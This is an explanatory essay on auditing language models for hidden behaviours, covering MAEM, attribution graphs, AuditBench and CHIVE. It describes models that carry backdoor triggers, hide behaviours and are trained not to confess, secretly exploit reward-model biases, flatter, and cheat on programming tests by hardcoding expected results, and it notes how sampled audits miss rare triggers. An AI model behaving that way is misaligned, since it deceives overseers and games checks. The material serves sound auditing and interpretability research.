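De Schamphelaere and colleagues answer the objection by noting that MAEM's output can be checked. Anyone can run a generated text through the original model and measure how strongly it activates the direction. The knowledge of the model that wrote the text then matters less, because a text based on a wrong guess will get a low score. This is a real advantage over descriptions, which need a judge. For a rank-1 adapter, an auditor can also record the one number that the adapter computes on the text. A large value shows that the adapter responds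 to that text, whatever model wrote it.

The check does not show why the text works or what other texts would work. A story about Oslo in winter might activate the adapter because of Norway, snow or capital cities, and the auditor would have to vary the text to find out. For the direction that an adapter writes, a high score shows that the text's activations in the host resemble the adapter's output, but not when the adapter produces that output. To confirm a suspected trigger, the auditor still has to run the adapted model on it. None of MAEM's texts for the adapters with numeric triggers contained the right code, so running the adapted models on those texts would almost certainly not have set off the backdoor.

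## What happens to visual inspection as models grow?

At one minute per item, a person can inspect every unit of a very small adapter in a working day, but inspecting every feature in a large dictionary would take two careers. Researchers therefore inspect only a selection of a large model's parts, or automate the inspection. Both save a lot of time, but a selection can leave out the part that matters. When AI agents searched language models for hidden behaviours, displays of activations helped them less than trying many varied prompts.

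### How long it takes to look at everything

The table starts from the rank-1 adapter that Ward and colleagues trained and counts 2,000 working hours as a year.

| What the person looks at | Number | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the adapter | 448 | 7.5 hours |
| Attention heads of its 32-billion-parameter host (64 layers of 40) | 2,560 | 43 hours |
| Pairs of the adapter's units | 100,128 | 10 months |
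| Pairs of the host's heads | 3.3 million | 27 years |
| Features in a dictionary of 10 million | 10 million | 83 years |

Pairs matter because parts of a network work together, as backup heads do. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts, so even for this adapter, nobody would look at all of them.

The number of attention heads grows fairly slowly. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) covers three versions of the code-writing model StarCoder2. The 3-billion-parameter version has 720 heads, and the 15-billion-parameter version has 1,920. But today's models also read longer texts, and each head's attention map grows with the square of the text's length. For 8,000 tokens, one map has 32 million cells, about as many as the pixels on four 4K screens. Shrinking the map to 1,000 by 1,000 pixels averages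 64 cells into each pixel, so a single weight of 1 among zeros would appear as 0.016.

The simplest way to save time is to inspect a random sample. A person could look at 300 of the 10 million features in five hours. If none of them related to deception, the person could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the dictionary did, which would still allow nearly 100,000 such features.

Ranking features works better when the auditor already has an example of the behaviour. Software can sort features by how much they affect the output on that example, and the auditor looks only at the top of the list. But a feature that is inactive on that example will be at the bottom, even if it controls the model's response to a rare trigger.

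### How an attribution graph works

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) combined ranking with pruning to draw an attribution graph, which shows the steps by which a model arrives at one word on one prompt.

Many neurons are polysemantic, so they first build a replacement model, in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder stand in for the MLP neurons. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rewriting a single vector. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

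a_ℓ = f(E_ℓ x_ℓ) and ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k≤ℓ D_k→ℓ a_k.

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and a_ℓ contains the feature activations computed from it. The function f sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make the predictions accurate while keeping the number of active features small. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

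The replacement model often gives a different answer from the original. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the two agreed on the most likely next token for only 50% of test prompts, in a set that excluded prompts on which the original was very confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back the error that the transcoder makes at each layer and fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their original values, so that the output matches the original exactly.

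The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest output words. An edge from node *s* to node *t* has the weight

A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t,

where a_s is the activation of *s*, and w_s→t is how strongly *t* responds to it on this prompt. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 6 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and 2 from an error node. A reader can attribute two thirds of the input to "Dallas", but cannot trace the 2 any further, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

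*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes a graph showing how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and another runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the path through "Texas", the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

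### What pruning leaves out

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues' software therefore keeps only the most influential nodes and edges. It estimates each node's influence by adding up the strengths of all paths from that node to the output. If "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "Austin", that path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The default settings typically cut the number of nodes by about 90% and the amount of explained behaviour by 20%.

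The next table compares different settings on one prompt, where the model completes an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors or removed nodes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

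At a minute per node, inspecting 55 nodes instead of 236 saves about three hours. Leaving out the rest is reasonable for someone who wants to know roughly how the model completes the acronym. It is riskier for an auditor, because a feature with little influence on this prompt may be decisive on another.

The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, one has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, so they already knew what contrast to look for.

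Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One failure involved a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse. Triggers for hidden behaviours may also be unusual text, so the graphs may work poorly on the prompts an auditor most needs to understand.

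In one success that resembles an audit, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to please reward models by exploiting their known biases, and to keep this aim secret. One feature represented those biases in training documents, and it was also active in all 100 short conversations tested. One of the model's habits was to add an unrequested verse about the task after a poem. Suppressing the bias feature and related ones reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. This is good causal evidence that the features contribute to the habit, but the researchers knew about the hidden aim before they started.

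Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, but they also split features more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features in larger transcoders tended to be active on fewer of these prompts. To make the graphs readable, the researchers grouped related features by hand, which takes time and probably loses information.

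The replacement model can also compute its results differently from the original. When the researchers changed some activations in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and a deeper original model has more layers over which they can grow.

Ameisen and colleagues checked their interpretations of individual features on addition problems by plotting each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots revealed many mistakes they had made when labelling features from examples. One feature seemed to represent sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most behaviours that interest an auditor can't be checked this way, because their possible inputs can't be laid out in such a grid.

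### Faster ways to read the graphs

The most obvious gap in the original graphs was that they treated attention weights as given. Kamath and colleagues published a QK attribution method a few months later that addresses this, and Neuronpedia (2026) now offers graphs that include attention.

Labelling has become much cheaper. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, report that annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature and sort the descriptions into groups, which cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. They also tested whether a language model could pick out a group's member from ten features, using 15 graphs that people had already annotated. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 81% with automatic groups of similar size, compared with 22% for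 random groups.

The researchers also annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. Another language model narrowed these down to 10, and the researchers found two of them interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the text had mentioned water, apparently because the model being studied was about to name a river. This is a good way to find something worth studying, but nobody looked at the other 990 graphs, so the researchers could have missed a rare and harmful mechanism. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

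Some researchers avoid training a dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are effectively neurons. In its tests, replacement models that kept only the most active neurons matched the original model's output probabilities better than those built from transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders clearly better than neurons on the measures they used, so it is still unclear which works better. Using neurons removes the need to train a dictionary, but the host model in the first table has about 1.8 million neurons, which would take 15 years to inspect.

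*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the process from finding the important neurons to describing groups of them. It also identifies a weakness of top-activating examples. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, activations depended more on text further back. *ADAG* therefore describes neurons by which earlier tokens activate them and which output words they affect, instead of by the text around their strongest activations.

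Improvements to the transcoders themselves now seem small. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers. Compared with a fixed number per layer, this raised completeness by 0.008 and the share of influence that reaches the output without passing through an error node by 0.04.

### AuditBench

An accurate display does not necessarily help anyone find a hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether displays help, using 56 models made by attaching rank-64 adapters to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as a preference for Russia's interests, appear only in certain contexts. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Sheshadri and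 colleagues then trained all of the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each configuration.

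With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, close to the figure of about 37% that Sheshadri and colleagues had reported in March 2026. The best tools used a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers. Success rose to 58.0% when the model continued raw text without a chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when the tool supplied the beginning of its answer. The agent did no better than the baseline when it had to write such prompts itself.

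Tools that read or changed activations helped much less. On models trained on documents and trained against confession with the weaker method, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it slightly. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model.

SAEs did help a lot in one case. A model trained on documents had learned to express scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The features included AI governance and criticism of government systems. These showed the agent the topic, but it still had to question the model about AI policy to discover the bias. The agent did even better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the prompt-writing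 tools.

The tool took the 50 strongest SAE features at each token of 50 prompts, so a single 40-token prompt would give 2,000 labels. Other language models then discarded features about syntax, along with token positions where the features had no common theme. The agent never received the raw output, which Sheshadri and colleagues say was too long and noisy for it to use.

Agents often failed even when a tool gave them good evidence, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found several reasons for it. Agents often ignored a useful tool, and in two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, they never used it. Some tools distracted them, such as one that made models admit to faults they did not have. Agents also failed to form the right hypothesis. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code, the SAE showed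 features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

A person might have made that connection. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, so the low scores for SAEs don't show that an expert would find them equally unhelpful. But a person would also need the filtering and would read far more slowly.

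### Can a reader of activations predict what causes a behaviour?

The behaviours in AuditBench came from narrow training, which tends to leave conspicuous traces. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested activation-reading tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model on many prompts, mostly from real users, and has another model pick out surprising answers. It then edits the prompts to find out what causes those answers.

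For example, misleading parameter names caused Google's Gemma 3 to misread a short piece of code and give the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues then gave an agent the original conversation and asked how likely a certain edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE with labelled features. None of these tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so weak agents are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers also had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night optimising how the agents used the tools, but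 this did not help.

The outputs usually mentioned both the possible cause and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the conversation. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour, so agents had to guess the connection from the two appearing close together. Attention maps and lists of top-activating examples have the same limitation, because they show what parts of a model respond to but not what causes the behaviour.

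The test excluded tools that intervene on the model, because an intervention could reveal the answer. It also covered only tools that read activations, so methods based on weights or circuits might do better. Anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead of predicting its result. Karvonen and colleagues still regard the failure as a bad sign for cases where nobody can run such a check, and they advise treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive.

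They also question how much the tools help form hypotheses. They looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

An adapter trained on a narrow topic is more like the AuditBench models, because an auditor can look for concepts unrelated to the prompt. If the adapter was trained on varied data, its odd behaviours may depend on ordinary details of the prompt, as Gemma's mistake did, so the CHIVE results are the better guide.

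### Having software look at the attention maps

Katzy and colleagues used an image network instead of a person to examine attention maps. They recorded maps from StarCoder2 as it filled gaps in Java code, hid half of each map, and trained the network to reconstruct the hidden part. Training used 72 million maps and took less than 100 hours of GPU time. A person who spent one minute on each map would need 600 working years. The researchers first had to put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale, because otherwise the few very large weights dominated and training failed.

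They then used the trained network to group each head's maps by similar patterns. Some patterns were familiar, such as diagonals and vertical stripes. Others contained nested squares, which the researchers had not seen described before and which did not appear when the input was random tokens.

The patterns carried some information about whether the model's answers were correct. A classifier given only the pattern each head had produced could predict correctness with 55% to 60% accuracy on several tasks and just over 70% on the best one, compared with 50% for guessing.

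Switching off the heads that mattered most to the classifier sometimes improved the model's accuracy. The largest net gain was 271 correct answers on 2,000 prompts, half of which the model had originally got wrong. Improvements occurred both when the heads' patterns indicated a correct answer and when they indicated a wrong one, so the patterns showed which heads to study but not whether a head was helping. Switching off more of these heads made accuracy collapse, whereas switching off random heads caused a gradual decline.

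Katzy and colleagues say their method finds patterns but does not explain them. They tested it only on Java and on inputs of 256 tokens. An attention map for 8,000 tokens has nearly a thousand times as many cells as one for 256.

### Does the size of the host matter if the module is small?

These difficulties suggest an argument against relying on visual inspection even for a tiny module. A person who views the whole module still can't fully understand what it does, because its effects pass through a host model that nobody can view completely.

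A person can view every unit in some modules. Viewing the 448 units of a rank-1 adapter takes a day, but the largest adapter that Masiak and colleagues trained has 19,600 units, which would take eight working weeks. Even then, the displays cover only the texts that the auditor chose.

How far a module's effects spread through the host depends on the kind of module and its place in the network. A linear probe doesn't affect the host. If a rank-1 adapter changes only the output matrix of the last MLP, only a rescaling and the unembedding matrix come after it, so the auditor can directly calculate which words the adapter makes more or less likely. An adapter in an early layer of a 64-layer host affects nearly everything after it, and the auditor can't read the result from the adapter's weights.

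Nobody can view a large host completely, but an auditor may not need to, because only the parts that respond to the module matter. An attribution graph could pick these parts out, but each prompt would need its own graph, and at present the graph would often fail to give a satisfying answer. Better tools might change this, so the argument describes a current limit and does not prove that the host is impossible to understand.

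The conclusion follows if understanding a module means knowing how it produces its effects. But an auditor who only wants to know what the effects are can run the same prompt with the adapter on and off. The comparison shows the adapter's total effect on that prompt, including everything the host does with the adapter's output. It doesn't require looking inside the host, and it is no harder to interpret for a host with 70 billion parameters than for one with 7 billion, though it takes more compute. None of the tools in AuditBench gave the agent this comparison, so the agent's success rates may understate what an auditor with a separate adapter and the original host could achieve.

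The reply covers only the inputs the auditor tests. In one AuditBench behaviour, the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves such a researcher. If an auditor compared the model with and without the adapter on 1,000 random conversations, there would be about a 90% chance of the sample including no such researcher.
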